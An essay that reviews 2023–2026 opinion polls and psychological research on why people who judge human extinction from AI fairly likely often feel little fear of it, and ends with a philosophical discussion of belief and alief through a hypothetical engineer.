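*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports two answers from the same 3,008 registered voters, polled in June 2026, though neither is about fear. Human extinction from AI seemed likely to 27% of them, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. The 25% who thought extinction likely but didn't name AI were about nine in ten of all those who thought it likely.

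It is too strong to say that these voters "don't care." A person can be frightened of AI and still vote based on rent and hospital bills, particularly if neither candidate seems able to do anything about AI. People can also rank other problems higher without dismissing the danger. In a third study from 2023, Rethink Priorities asked people who disagreed that extinction from AI should be a global priority to explain why. *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023) reports that 36% said other problems mattered more, and 23% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction.

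*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a survey of the audience at the Harvard event in March 2026. The organisers asked about perceived risk, confidence and priority before and after the discussion, but they didn't ask about fear. A question about fear could have shown whether people's feelings changed when their estimates did.

### Worry since 2023

Rethink Priorities has continued to ask about daily worry in Pulse, its large survey of US attitudes. In the second wave, which ran from February to April 2025 with about 5,600 adults, 37% worried only a little and 19% not at all. The combined share was 56%, down from 68% in June 2023. Rethink Priorities estimates a 59% chance that a randomly chosen adult from early 2025 worried more than one from April 2023, where 50% would mean no change.

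Most of the increase came before the first wave of Pulse in the summer of 2024. Comparing that wave with the second gives a figure of only 51%. Rethink Priorities thought worry might be levelling off as people got used to AI, and planned to check this in a third wave later in 2025.

More recent polls suggest that unease about AI has continued to grow, although they ask different questions. In *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, McClain and Park (2026) say concern is still rising among young adults, who worry about losing jobs. In a poll by YouGov (2026) that spring, 54% of Americans said they were cautious about advances in AI and 47% said they were concerned. Respondents could choose several feelings, so the two groups overlap. People can also be cautious about a technology without fearing it.

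After Evan Hubinger's warning in September 2026, several polling organisations asked about the end of humanity. Public First polled 2,064 US adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September. According to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17% believed that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate risk. These answers show how people judged the risk, but not how many were frightened. They are also hard to convert into probabilities, because one person's "moderate risk" may be 5% and another's 40%.

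Most of the other polls measure "concern", which mixes belief with feeling. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 46% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about the possibility of AI ending the human race. Rethink Priorities pointed out that respondents might have been reporting how probable extinction seemed, how bad it would be, or how anxious they were. To avoid this ambiguity, it asked about worry in daily life, and found that only 28% worried a fair amount or more, even though its question covered every negative effect of AI.

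YouGov's respondents seem to have treated concern and likelihood as different things. When YouGov asked about nine possible causes of extinction, the order by likelihood differed somewhat from the order by concern. AI was near the bottom by likelihood, with 44% calling it at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, compared with 70% for nuclear weapons. Concern was higher among people who used AI often (63%) than among those who never used it (37%). This fits Joe Carlsmith's experience of becoming more afraid after using the models of 2023, but people who were already interested in AI may have been more likely to use it.

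The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, which reports that 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. The increase from YouGov's 46% in 2023 may overstate any rise in fear, because the new question concerned only whether AI "could potentially threaten" survival, and people can be concerned about a possibility they consider remote.

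The table below shows how much poll results can depend on the question. YouGov asked about technology in general in March 2026, and The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September.

| Poll | What respondents rated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, June 2023 | Worry in daily life about AI's negative effects | 32% more than a little |
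| YouGov in 2023, cited by Rethink Priorities | Concern about the possibility that AI will end the human race | 46% very or somewhat |
| YouGov, March 2026 | Concern that a technology will end the human race | 41% very or somewhat |
| Reuters/Ipsos in September 2026, reported by The Straits Times | Worry that AI companies have done too little to prevent serious harm to society | 73% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat |

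AI is a technology, so anyone concerned that AI will end the human race should also be concerned that a technology will. Yet fewer people expressed concern about "a technology" in 2026 than about AI three years earlier. The word "AI" may bring to mind a particular picture, perhaps from a film, that "a technology" doesn't. The two results of 73% match only by coincidence, since serious harm to society includes outcomes much less severe than extinction.

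YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares the same kind of concern in 2023 and September 2026, which makes the change easier to interpret than if the figures came from different organisations. Concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives (45% to 44%). Both groups lived through the same three years of AI development, so their politics must have affected how they responded to it or how they answered the question.

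Other polls from the same month show smaller political differences. In the Politico poll, 17% of both the right and the left thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, although the left was more likely to see a significant risk. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried about AI models independently harming people, and that views on AI didn't closely follow party or age. YouGov's larger difference may therefore come from its wording, or from comparing liberals with conservatives instead of supporters of the two parties.

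### Extinction compared with other harms

People might report little worry about extinction from AI because they worry about its other dangers instead, or because other concerns keep them from worrying much about AI at all. The polls suggest the first explanation. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents harming humanity on their own.

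In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) of the University of Zurich tested whether stories about extinction distract people from the harm that AI already does. They ran three experiments with 10,800 participants in total in the US and the UK. Some participants read five headlines and opening paragraphs about existential risk, some read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and others read about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The texts were real news items, which the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite in one style so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results.

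The participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant it would be. They rated existential risks lower than present harms on capability and likelihood, even when they had just read about extinction. Reading about extinction raised the rating of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It had no consistent effect on ratings of present harms, so the results gave little support to the distraction theory.

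Hoes and Gilardi describe these results as showing what people are "concerned" about, but the ratings measure beliefs about AI rather than fear. The second experiment also asked about feelings towards AI, but the article doesn't report the answers. So these experiments show that a few news stories can slightly shift a belief about extinction, but not whether the readers became more afraid.

Participants in the study rated the impact of existential risks about as high as that of present harms and benefits. Both ratings were probably near the top of the ten-point scale, which left participants no way to show how much worse extinction would be than a harm such as widespread misinformation. If fear has a similar upper limit, it could not grow in proportion to the harm.

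*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) later measured which messages would move people to act. It tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 US respondents in October 2025. Respondents saw four messages at a time and chose the most and the least compelling. Each person did this 15 times, so they saw a typical message three or four times. This method forces people to choose, whereas an ordinary rating scale would let them call everything important.

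Messages about jobs performed best, followed by messages about children, and messages about existential risk had the lowest average. According to the paper's summary, existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24 and second from last in some other groups.

This doesn't mean that people found extinction less frightening than unemployment, because scores in this kind of test are relative. A theme can come last even if every message moves people to some extent. A frightening message may also seem a poor reason to sign a petition if the reader can't see how signing would help. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death and struggle with dangers they have never experienced. Both ideas are plausible, but the test didn't measure why people chose the messages they did.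 The wording of single messages also mattered. One line about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality lowered the average for the mental health theme.

### Probability and concern among experts

The AI Impacts survey of 2023 asked AI researchers about concern as well as probability. More than half thought that "substantial" or "extreme" concern was warranted about six scenarios, including the spread of false information, authoritarian control of populations and worsening inequality. But this is a judgement about how people should respond, and a researcher can make it without feeling worried.

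Severin Field's survey of 111 experts has the same limitation, since none of its nine statements was about the respondents' own feelings. In the survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to 120%, so at least 20% must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since people can exaggerate a danger that still deserves attention. But the overlap means we can't read the 77% as the share of experts who are worried.

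*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* measured something closer to personal concern by asking 272 AI experts to choose the three kinds of risk that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%. The experts' concerns didn't always match their severity ratings. For example, overreliance on AI and its unsafe use came eighth for concern but only twentieth out of 24 for severity. However, the experts chose their concerns from the whole list and rated severity only for risks in their own field, so the difference might come from experts worrying about subjects they knew less well.

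Researchers at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3.4% of the 3,718 answers analysed were about existential risk. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, followed by misuse and misinformation. Another 4% named the difficulty of aligning or controlling AI, which can also be a worry about catastrophe.

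Karanam takes this as a correction to headlines about extinction, and it does show that few researchers put extinction first. But a researcher could give extinction a 10% chance and still name misinformation, because she thinks misinformation is nearly certain and sees it every day. The question also doesn't measure how strong each worry is. The 3.4% includes everyone who ranked extinction first, however faint the worry, and leaves out anyone who is terrified of extinction but slightly more afraid of military AI.

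## Why fear does not track probability

The polls show that some Americans give extinction from AI a substantial probability but hardly worry about it. Psychologists found similar mismatches decades earlier in studies of electric shocks, floods and nuclear war. The broadest explanation is the risk-as-feelings hypothesis. In *Risk as Feelings*, Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) argue that people both judge how likely and how bad an outcome is and react to the risk with a feeling such as fear or dread. The judgement and the feeling influence each other but depend on different things, so a person can judge a danger to be serious and feel little, or the reverse.

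Fear here means a feeling that a person has now, while thinking about the danger. Loewenstein and colleagues call this an anticipatory emotion. An anticipated emotion is one that the person only expects to have later. In 2022, for example, AI didn't scare Joe Carlsmith much yet, but he expected that it would later.

### Vividness, nearness and experience

People tend to fear what they can picture. In an experiment by Eric Johnson and colleagues (1993), participants would pay more for flight insurance against death from "terrorist acts" than against death from "all possible causes". Insurance against all causes is worth more, since it covers terrorism too, but "all possible causes" brings no scene to mind. Flood insurance is hard to sell even when heavily subsidised, and Loewenstein and colleagues count floods among the hazards people picture only faintly.

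For AI, this predicts that two people with the same credence will differ in fear if only one can imagine how the catastrophe would happen. Carlsmith's trouble picturing an AI catastrophe is consistent with this prediction. A proper test would tell people the same probability, describe the catastrophe to them either concretely or abstractly, and then measure their fear.

Fear also grows as a danger gets closer in time. In a 1976 experiment, Alan Monat told participants that they would receive an electric shock after 1, 3 or 12 minutes. With longer waits, their hearts beat more slowly, they sweated less and they reported less anxiety, although the shock was equally certain in each case.

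Personal experience also affects fear, and not only by teaching people how likely something is. People who have been through a flood or an earthquake, or know someone who has, are much more likely to buy insurance. This remained true when Howard Kunreuther and colleagues (1978) controlled for how likely people thought another disaster was. Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, so this source of fear is missing.

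Evolution may make some fears easier to learn. Monkeys raised in cages aren't afraid of snakes at first, but they quickly learn to be after watching another monkey react to one with fear. They didn't learn to fear flowers from a tape in which a monkey seemed equally afraid of one. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that people are similarly slow to fear cars, guns and cigarettes, even when they know the danger. By the same reasoning, people would also be slow to fear a data centre.

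### How little probability matters

The most direct evidence on probability comes from experiments in which participants waited through a countdown to a possible painful shock while researchers measured their heart rate and sweating. Loewenstein and colleagues report that participants reacted more strongly when they expected a stronger shock, but that the probability of the shock made no difference unless it was zero. Their explanation is that fear responds to a mental image of being shocked, which is the same whether the shock is likely or not.

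Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people for the most they would pay to avoid either losing $20 or receiving a brief, painful shock. To avoid losing the money, participants would pay $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. To avoid the shock, they would pay $7 at 1% and $10 at 99%, so a 99-fold increase in probability raised the price by less than half.

If avoiding a nearly certain shock is worth $10, a participant who multiplied probability by harm would pay about 10 cents to avoid a 1% chance of one. By that standard, the $7 was about 70 times too high, while the $1 that people would pay to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20 was only five times too high.

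*Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001) also reported that people's preference between two prizes could reverse when the odds of getting them changed. When 40 participants chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star, 35% preferred the kiss if they were certain to get their choice, and 70% preferred it if they had a 1% chance. This is apparently because a small chance of a kiss is still exciting, while a small chance of $50 isn't worth much.

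FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one attempt to repeat this last result, in its entry for *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, and marks it as failed. Of the 7,218 participants, 51% preferred the kiss when it was certain and 47% when it was unlikely, a small difference in the opposite direction to the original. The replication didn't cover the prices for avoiding a shock, but its failure is a reason to be careful with them, since they come from the same research programme.

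There is also more direct evidence against a special response to shocks. In *A shocking experiment* (2007), participants chose between lotteries whose outcomes were real shocks, and the researchers estimated how much weight people gave to each probability. They used a formula that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed in 1992:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Here p is the stated probability, w(p) is the weight it receives in the decision, and γ measures how far the weights depart from the probabilities. If γ is 1, the two are equal. For losses of money, Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ at 0.69, which gives a 1% chance a weight of about 4% and a 99% chance a weight of about 95%. People with these weights would pay about 24 times as much to avoid the likely loss as to avoid the unlikely one. *A shocking experiment* reports estimates similar to those from earlier studies of money.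 If these estimates are right, people who choose between real shocks distort probabilities somewhat but don't come close to ignoring them.

*The Affect Gap in Risky Choice* (Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz, 2014) found a larger effect of feeling on choice, though the outcomes were imagined. The researchers first asked 40 students how much they would pay to avoid each of 12 drug side effects. Each student then chose between pairs of drugs with different risks, and between lotteries that replaced each side effect with a loss of the amount the student had named. Suppose a student would pay 20 francs to avoid fever and 25 to avoid insomnia. One drug causes fever with a probability of 15%, for an expected loss of 3 francs, and the other causes insomnia with a probability of 10%, for an expected loss of 2.50 francs. A student who weighs the probabilities should choose the drug that causes insomnia,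 while one who looks only at the worst outcome should choose the drug that causes fever.

On average, students' choices between drugs differed from their choices between the matching lotteries 46.4% of the time. They chose the option with the better expected value in 61.0% of the money problems but only 49.4% of the drug problems. Some of the reversals must be random, since people often change their minds when they face the same choice twice. But in a later study that tracked what participants looked at, they paid less attention to the probabilities when choosing between side effects, which random error wouldn't explain.

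These experiments are stronger evidence that probability is weakly linked to immediate fear than that it is weakly linked to choice. If fear of AI works like fear of a shock, people will hardly feel the difference when their estimate of the chance of extinction rises from 1% to 20%, but may feel it strongly when it rises from zero to 1%. A pollster could test this by comparing how worried people are when they put the chance at 0%, 1% and 20%. Rethink Priorities' regression, which linked worry less closely to extinction than to general harm, offers only indirect support.

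Because fear changes little with probability, a person's credence is a poor guide to how afraid they are. But this doesn't explain why many people are calm. The participants who would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a shock were reacting too strongly for the probability, so on this evidence alone, someone who gives extinction a 1% chance should be nearly as frightened as someone who considers it certain. To explain why many people with a much higher credence hardly worry, we need something that weakens fear at every probability.

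### Dread, the unknown and the affect heuristic

From the 1970s, Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people to rate hazards such as nuclear power on many qualities besides how many people they kill. The ratings clustered into two main factors, called dread and unknown risk. Hazards score high on dread when people feel they lack control over them, see them as potentially catastrophic and dread them. They score high on unknown risk when they seem new, poorly understood, impossible to observe or slow to cause harm. Nuclear power scored high on both factors, and people saw it as very risky even though experts expected it to kill few people.

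Extinction from AI would presumably score high on both factors as well. It would be the largest possible catastrophe, and its victims would have no control over it. The technology is new, and the harm may be years away. So people should find AI unusually frightening, but most of the polls show the opposite.

This prediction is weaker than it looks. The dread factor partly measures how much dread people feel, so a high score describes their fear more than it explains it. Delay makes a harm seem more unknown, which should increase fear, but in Monat's experiment a delayed shock caused less fear. Slovic's ratings measure how risky a technology seems to people when they are asked about it, and people can call something very risky and still go months without thinking about it.

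The affect heuristic is Slovic's name for using a general feeling about something as a shortcut to judging its risk. *Risk Perception and Affect* (2006) contrasts this with risk as analysis, in which people use logic and evidence. Risky activities often have large benefits, because otherwise people wouldn't tolerate them. But people tend to think that the riskier something is, the less useful it is, and they see whatever they like as both useful and safe.

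Melissa Finucane and colleagues tested this in 2000 by giving participants information about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology. Those told its benefits were high judged its risks to be lower, although they had learned nothing about the risks. Efendic (2021) repeated the experiment in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*. Both of the paper's large studies found a strong negative relationship between judged risks and judged benefits across three technologies, so this result is better supported than the one about kisses.

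The affect heuristic predicts that someone who enjoys using a chatbot will think extinction from AI is less likely than someone who finds the chatbot unpleasant, even if they have read the same arguments. Feelings and probability estimates would then influence each other, so fear and probability estimates should agree more often than they do. Rethink Priorities found that worry about AI is correlated with expecting it to do more harm than good. This fits the heuristic, but a correlation can't show whether a dislike of AI caused the worry.

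Even feelings that have nothing to do with a hazard can change how likely it seems. Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky (1983) found that people who had just read a sad newspaper story gave higher estimates of deaths from unrelated causes such as floods and disease. A person's mood may therefore slightly affect their p(doom).

### Learning from description and from experience

Elke Weber, one of the psychologists behind the risk-as-feelings hypothesis, used a related idea in 2006 to explain why global warming did not yet scare people. People can learn about a risk from a description, such as a report that gives probabilities, or from their own experience, and Weber argued that experience affects feelings more strongly. Scientists' climate warnings are descriptions, while the weather most people in rich countries had experienced so far was mostly harmless.

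Experience can also make rare disasters seem less likely than they are. Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev (2004) gave participants several choices, including one between losing 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32. Some participants read the probabilities, while others had to learn them by pressing two buttons on a computer and seeing how many points each press would have lost them. Of those who read the probabilities, 64% chose the certain loss, compared with only 28% of those who learned from experience.

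Small samples are a large part of the reason. Participants pressed the buttons about 15 times in total, or seven or eight times per button. The chance of never seeing a 10% event in seven tries is 0.9⁷, or about 48%, so nearly half of the participants could have seen a button that seemed completely safe.

No living person has seen human extinction, so experience is always a misleading guide to its risk. If experience drives feelings, people should feel safe from AI until it causes serious harm, whatever probability they have read. Afterward, they may overreact for a while, because people who learn from experience give recent events too much weight.

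The evidence about AI is mixed. Carlsmith, Yoshua Bengio and perhaps the frequent users in YouGov's 2023 poll became more concerned through using AI, although their experience of it was presumably mostly harmless. Seeing what AI could do may have been enough to make the danger feel closer.

### Getting used to a danger

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that happens repeatedly without consequences. Psychologists can teach an animal to fear a tone by playing it before a shock. If they then play the tone many times without the shock, the fear fades but doesn't disappear completely, and a single new shock can bring it back.

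Millions of people now use AI every day without obvious harm. If habituation applies to them, they should become less afraid of AI even if they think an existential catastrophe is just as likely as before, and a serious accident should quickly restore the fear. Rethink Priorities suspected something like this in 2025, but later polls suggest that unease has kept growing. Habituation could still have slowed that growth, but detecting this would require following the same people for several years and recording what they used AI for.

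Fear can also fade as warnings become familiar. A reader who has seen ten headlines about the end of humanity may react less to the eleventh, even if the evidence behind it is better.

### Psychological distance

In Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman's theory, an event is psychologically distant if it is far in the future, far away, likely to affect other people or unlikely to happen. People think about distant events in abstract terms and near ones in detail, so a distant event should be harder to picture.

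Ned Welch showed in 1999 that people can change their minds as an event gets closer. He offered students $1 to tell a joke in front of their class the following week. Nine agreed, but six of them backed out when the time came. None of the 49 students who had refused changed their minds. In a second version, 6% of students who watched a frightening film clip before deciding agreed, compared with 33% of the others, which suggests that fear made the students in the first version back out.

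If this applies to AI, a person who keeps the same p(doom) but comes to expect the catastrophe in five years instead of fifty should become more afraid. Evan Hubinger's warning may have attracted attention partly because he said "within the next decade". But the experiments tested much shorter waits, which is a serious problem for applying them to AI. Monat's longest wait was 12 minutes and Welch's was a week. They don't show whether a danger ten years away feels different from one thirty years away, or whether both are too distant to cause much fear.

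Research on climate change has also made psychologists less confident that distance explains a lack of concern. Anne van Valkengoed and colleagues (2023) argued that most people already see climate change as something happening now and near them, and that making it seem closer doesn't reliably lead them to do more about it.

### Numbers of victims

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton used the term "psychic numbing" for the loss of feeling he observed in survivors of Hiroshima. Slovic later applied it to people who hear about mass deaths far away. In a 1997 study by David Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, participants valued saving 4,500 lives in a refugee camp more when the camp held 11,000 people than when it held 250,000.

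In *Music, pandas, and muggers*, Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004) tried to separate feeling from calculation by studying donations to save either one panda or four. People gave more for four when dots represented the pandas, but about the same for four as for one when pictures did. Hsee and Rottenstreich conclude that people pay little attention to the amount of something when they value it by feeling, but take the amount into account when they calculate.

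A better-known claim, that people give more to help one named victim than to help many, has not replicated well. In the original experiment, by Deborah Small and colleagues (2007), people gave more after reading about a hungry girl called Rokia than after reading statistics about millions of people in need. Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated it with about a thousand participants and found no such effect. People's feelings may still fail to grow with the number of victims, but one victim doesn't reliably move them more than a million do.

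If feelings level off in this way, the thought of AI killing eight billion people will be little more frightening than the thought of it killing eight million. The similar impact ratings in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments look like an example, but they can't confirm it because of the limits of the rating scale.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 2,507 people how bad they think extinction is. The participants were British students and members of the public in the UK and the US. Most agreed that humanity should prevent extinction. The researchers also described three outcomes, based on a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. They asked whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead, or between 80% and everyone dead. Only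 a minority chose the second, as people who find extinction uniquely bad would.

A person who counts every death equally would give the same answer as the majority, so this need not be another example of numbing. In a world of eight billion, going from no deaths to 80% kills 6.4 billion people, and going from 80% to 100% kills another 1.6 billion. Extinction is uniquely bad only to someone who also counts what would have come later, such as future generations. More participants found it uniquely bad when Schubert and colleagues asked them to consider the long-term consequences. The same happened when the question was about an animal species instead of humans, perhaps because people think less about each animal's suffering when they think of a species dying out.

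The study suggests that when people think about extinction, they focus on the immediate deaths, though it didn't measure fear or deal specifically with extinction caused by AI. This focus can't explain much of the calm about AI, because a catastrophe that kills billions is terrible even if humanity recovers.

People's priorities are slightly more direct evidence about their fear. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues released a preprint, *How Important Is the End of Humanity?*, in 2023, before their 2026 paper, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. In the preprint, the median American gave extinction from any cause a 5% chance this century, but said the chance would have to be around 30% before preventing it became the highest priority. These respondents treated a 5% chance of everyone dying as one serious problem among several. They may also have been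 unafraid of it, but we can't tell that from a ranking of priorities.

### The finite pool of worry

Elke Weber has also argued that people have a finite pool of worry, so that when one concern grows, others shrink. Her evidence included a study of Argentine farmers. When the farmers became more worried about one risk, such as the climate, they became less worried about others, such as politics, although those risks hadn't changed. If she is right, fear of AI should fall during a recession or a war.

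Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, compare superintelligence to the Siberian tiger, which attracts far more public concern than the endangered sandy blind mole-rat. Skynet, the hostile AI of the *Terminator* films, has given people a dramatic picture of an AI catastrophe, and climate change has no equivalent. Agar and Vilaça fear that people will therefore worry too much about AI and too little about the climate. They call a film an extrinsic cause of worry because it can increase worry without providing any evidence, whereas a new scientific report is an intrinsic cause.

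Agar and Vilaça's argument is philosophical, and they offer no data on how much worry *Terminator* has caused. They also decline to estimate how likely a hostile superintelligence is, so they can't show that people worry about it more than they should. Most people in Rethink Priorities' polls worried little about AI in general, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear of Skynet has used up their capacity for worry.

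The COVID-19 pandemic allowed researchers to test the idea of a finite pool of worry, because it gave many people a major new worry within weeks. Darrick Evensen and colleagues (2021) found little sign that the pandemic reduced concern about climate change in the UK. Matthew Sisco and colleagues (2023) found that people who worried more about COVID-19 tended to worry more about the climate too, but that the pandemic drew attention away from the climate. So attention may be limited in a way that worry isn't. The passage that Agar and Vilaça quote from Weber is also about how much attention people have, so it doesn't support a limit on worry.

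The closest thing to a test for AI is Hoes and Gilardi's finding that news about extinction didn't consistently distract people from present harms. However, this finding is about beliefs rather than worry.

### Nuclear war and other ends of the world

Nuclear war is the best-studied case of people living under a threat to civilisation. Susan Fiske (1987) reviewed surveys of what ordinary Americans believed, felt and did about it. The typical person thought nuclear war was not very probable, imagined it would be horrific and didn't expect to survive it. Yet they seldom worried about it and did nothing to prevent it. Antinuclear activists worried more and were more confident that their own actions could make a difference.

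This precedent is evidence against the idea that people are calm about AI only because they can't picture the catastrophe. Americans in the 1980s had seen photographs of Hiroshima and films about nuclear war, and many had practised hiding under their desks at school. The missiles could have arrived within half an hour. Vivid images may increase fear while people are looking at them, but they evidently weren't enough to keep most people worried from day to day. According to Fiske, people mostly pictured destroyed buildings when they imagined nuclear war, whereas survivors of the atomic bombings remembered human suffering, so even a vivid picture may leave out what is most frightening.

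The nuclear precedent has limits. If people thought nuclear war was improbable, some of their calm matched their beliefs. "Not very probable" could mean 1% or 30%, but because fear varies little with probability, either should have produced considerable fear. People also had decades to get used to the threat of nuclear war, which may explain some of their calm. AI has only recently become a widely discussed danger, and its future course is less familiar.

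In a more recent study, Matthew Billet and colleagues surveyed more than 3,000 people in the US and Canada about the end of the world. About a third of the Americans expected it within their lifetime. People's beliefs also differed in other ways, including whether they thought humans or a god would cause the end and whether they expected it to be good or bad. A believer who expects to be saved may consider the end near and certain and look forward to it. A pollster could easily mistake that person for someone who believes a terrible catastrophe is coming but can't feel afraid of it.

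### Where the mechanisms disagree about AI

Some of these mechanisms would make people more afraid of AI than they would be if fear followed probability, and others would make them less afraid. The table gives the direction of each prediction and the relevant evidence about AI. "Extrapolated" means the prediction comes from studies of other dangers.

| Mechanism | Prediction for fear of AI extinction | Evidence about AI |
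|---|---|---|
| Flat response to probability | Too strong at a low credence | Indirect, from Rethink Priorities |
| Vividness | Weak without a picture, strong with one | Carlsmith's account only |
| Dread and the unknown | Strong | Extrapolated from other technologies |
| Affect heuristic | Weak in people who like AI | A correlation that fits |
| Learning from experience | Weak until AI does serious harm | Mixed |
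| Habituation | Falls with harmless use | Mixed |
| Psychological distance | Rises as the expected date approaches | Extrapolated from minutes and days |
| Insensitivity to numbers | Little stronger than for a smaller disaster | Hoes and Gilardi's ratings, limited by their scale |
| Finite pool of worry | Falls when other worries grow | Hoes and Gilardi found no such trade-off in beliefs |

With this many mechanisms, a psychologist can easily explain any result afterwards, attributing calm to distance and habituation, or fear to dread and *Terminator*. The mechanisms are more useful when they predict something that would otherwise be surprising. For example, a takeover that nobody can describe should be less frightening because it is hard to picture, but more frightening because it is mysterious. An experimenter could test which effect is stronger by giving two groups the same probability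 and date, describing the takeover in detail to only one of them, and seeing which group is more afraid.

The mechanisms can also act at different times. Most days, an AI catastrophe seems distant and abstract, and people have little reason to think about it. When a warning or an accident makes the news, the catastrophe briefly seems close and easy to picture. Because probability has only a weak effect on fear, even people who think extinction unlikely may then feel strongly afraid. This would fit someone who is frightened by a headline but returns to work within an hour.

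Fear can then lead people to judge a risk to be higher, which frightens them more. Loewenstein and colleagues describe public panics that grow this way until concern collapses as suddenly as it began, usually without any change in the danger itself. The polls from September 2026 came within weeks of Hubinger's warning. If part of the concern they recorded was a reaction of this kind, concern will be lower in later polls, even if nothing has happened to make AI safer.

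## Believing a danger without feeling it

Suppose Nora, a software engineer, sincerely says there is a 30% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2060. She worked out the figure herself and can explain how. Yet the danger doesn't feel real to her, and she isn't suppressing any fear. She may feel nothing because the danger seems distant, because she is used to the idea, or because she can't picture it clearly, but these explanations don't settle whether she believes what she says.

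Nora thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will cause extinction, and so that it probably won't. Someone who tells her that she doesn't really believe this may mean that her true credence is lower, or that her credence lacks something that usually comes with belief. Philosophers have described people like Nora in several ways, and they disagree about which of these complaints is fair.

### Alief

The Grand Canyon Skywalk, which opened in 2007, is a glass-floored walkway about 4,000 feet above the canyon bottom. A reporter saw one visitor clutch the side and a guard's arm, too frightened to move to the transparent centre. Gendler (2008), in *Alief and Belief*, argues that visitors like her believe the walkway is safe, since nobody with the slightest doubt would step onto it. But they also have what Gendler calls an alief, an automatic state that combines a representation, a feeling and a readiness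 to act. On the Skywalk, these are the sight of a long drop, fear and an urge to retreat.

Gendler argues that visitors who hesitate on the Skywalk believe it is safe. They say so when asked, and they would bet on it. Someone who leaves her umbrella at home may hesitate at the door because it could rain, but the visitors aren't gambling. They also haven't forgotten that the glass is solid, or they would do something more dramatic than hesitate.

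An experiment by the psychologist Paul Rozin and colleagues (1990) shows how little an alief depends on what a person thinks. Participants watched an experimenter pour sugar into two bottles. They then chose which bottle to label "sucrose, table sugar" and which to label "not sodium cyanide, not poison". Many were still reluctant to drink Kool-Aid sweetened from the "not poison" bottle. Gendler concludes that two descriptions can set off different aliefs even in someone who knows they are equivalent. Nora might therefore feel nothing at "a 30% chance of human extinction" and flinch at "a 30% chance that everyone on your street is killed", though she knows that human extinction would include everyone on her street.

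Nora is the reverse of the visitor on the Skywalk. She believes there is danger, but her alief has a content something like "ordinary morning, all fine, carry on". The nearest case in Gendler's paper comes from Gendler's own life. She had left her wallet at home before a trip, so she borrowed cash from a friend, then searched her bag for the wallet to put the money in, even as she was explaining to him that she didn't have it. Her habit persisted despite what she knew. Her companion paper, *Alief in Action (and Reaction)* (2008), describes alief as an innate or habitual tendency to respond to something in a particular way, and Nora has had thousands of ordinary mornings in which to form the habit.

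The reversal weakens the comparison, however. The visitor has a fear that her belief can't explain, whereas Nora lacks a fear, and explaining that may not require any special mental state, because nothing in her kitchen looks dangerous enough to alarm her. The visitor is also certain that she is safe, so her fear contradicts her belief. Nora thinks there is a 70% chance that the world will carry on, so her calm conflicts only with the other 30%.

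On Gendler's account, Nora's credence is still 30%. Gendler does think something is wrong when a person's aliefs and beliefs conflict. But the fault is in Nora's response, and she can't correct it just by deciding to, because aliefs come from associations built up through experience.

The philosopher Andy Egan and other critics have objected that alief may be only a bundle of familiar states, a thought plus a feeling plus an urge, and needs no name of its own. Gendler replies that needing three words to describe a state doesn't show that it is made of three other states. She thinks the combined state comes first, that humans share it with other animals, and that belief, desire and imagination may develop out of it.

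Her reply shows that the objection isn't conclusive, but it doesn't establish that alief is a single state. It would help to know whether the parts come and go together. If a sedative took away a visitor's fear but left the drop looking just as deep, that would be evidence that alief is a bundle of separate states. The answer matters to psychologists but makes little difference to Nora. Even if "alief" is just shorthand for an everyday scene, a calm mood and a readiness to carry on, she can have all of these and a credence of 30%.

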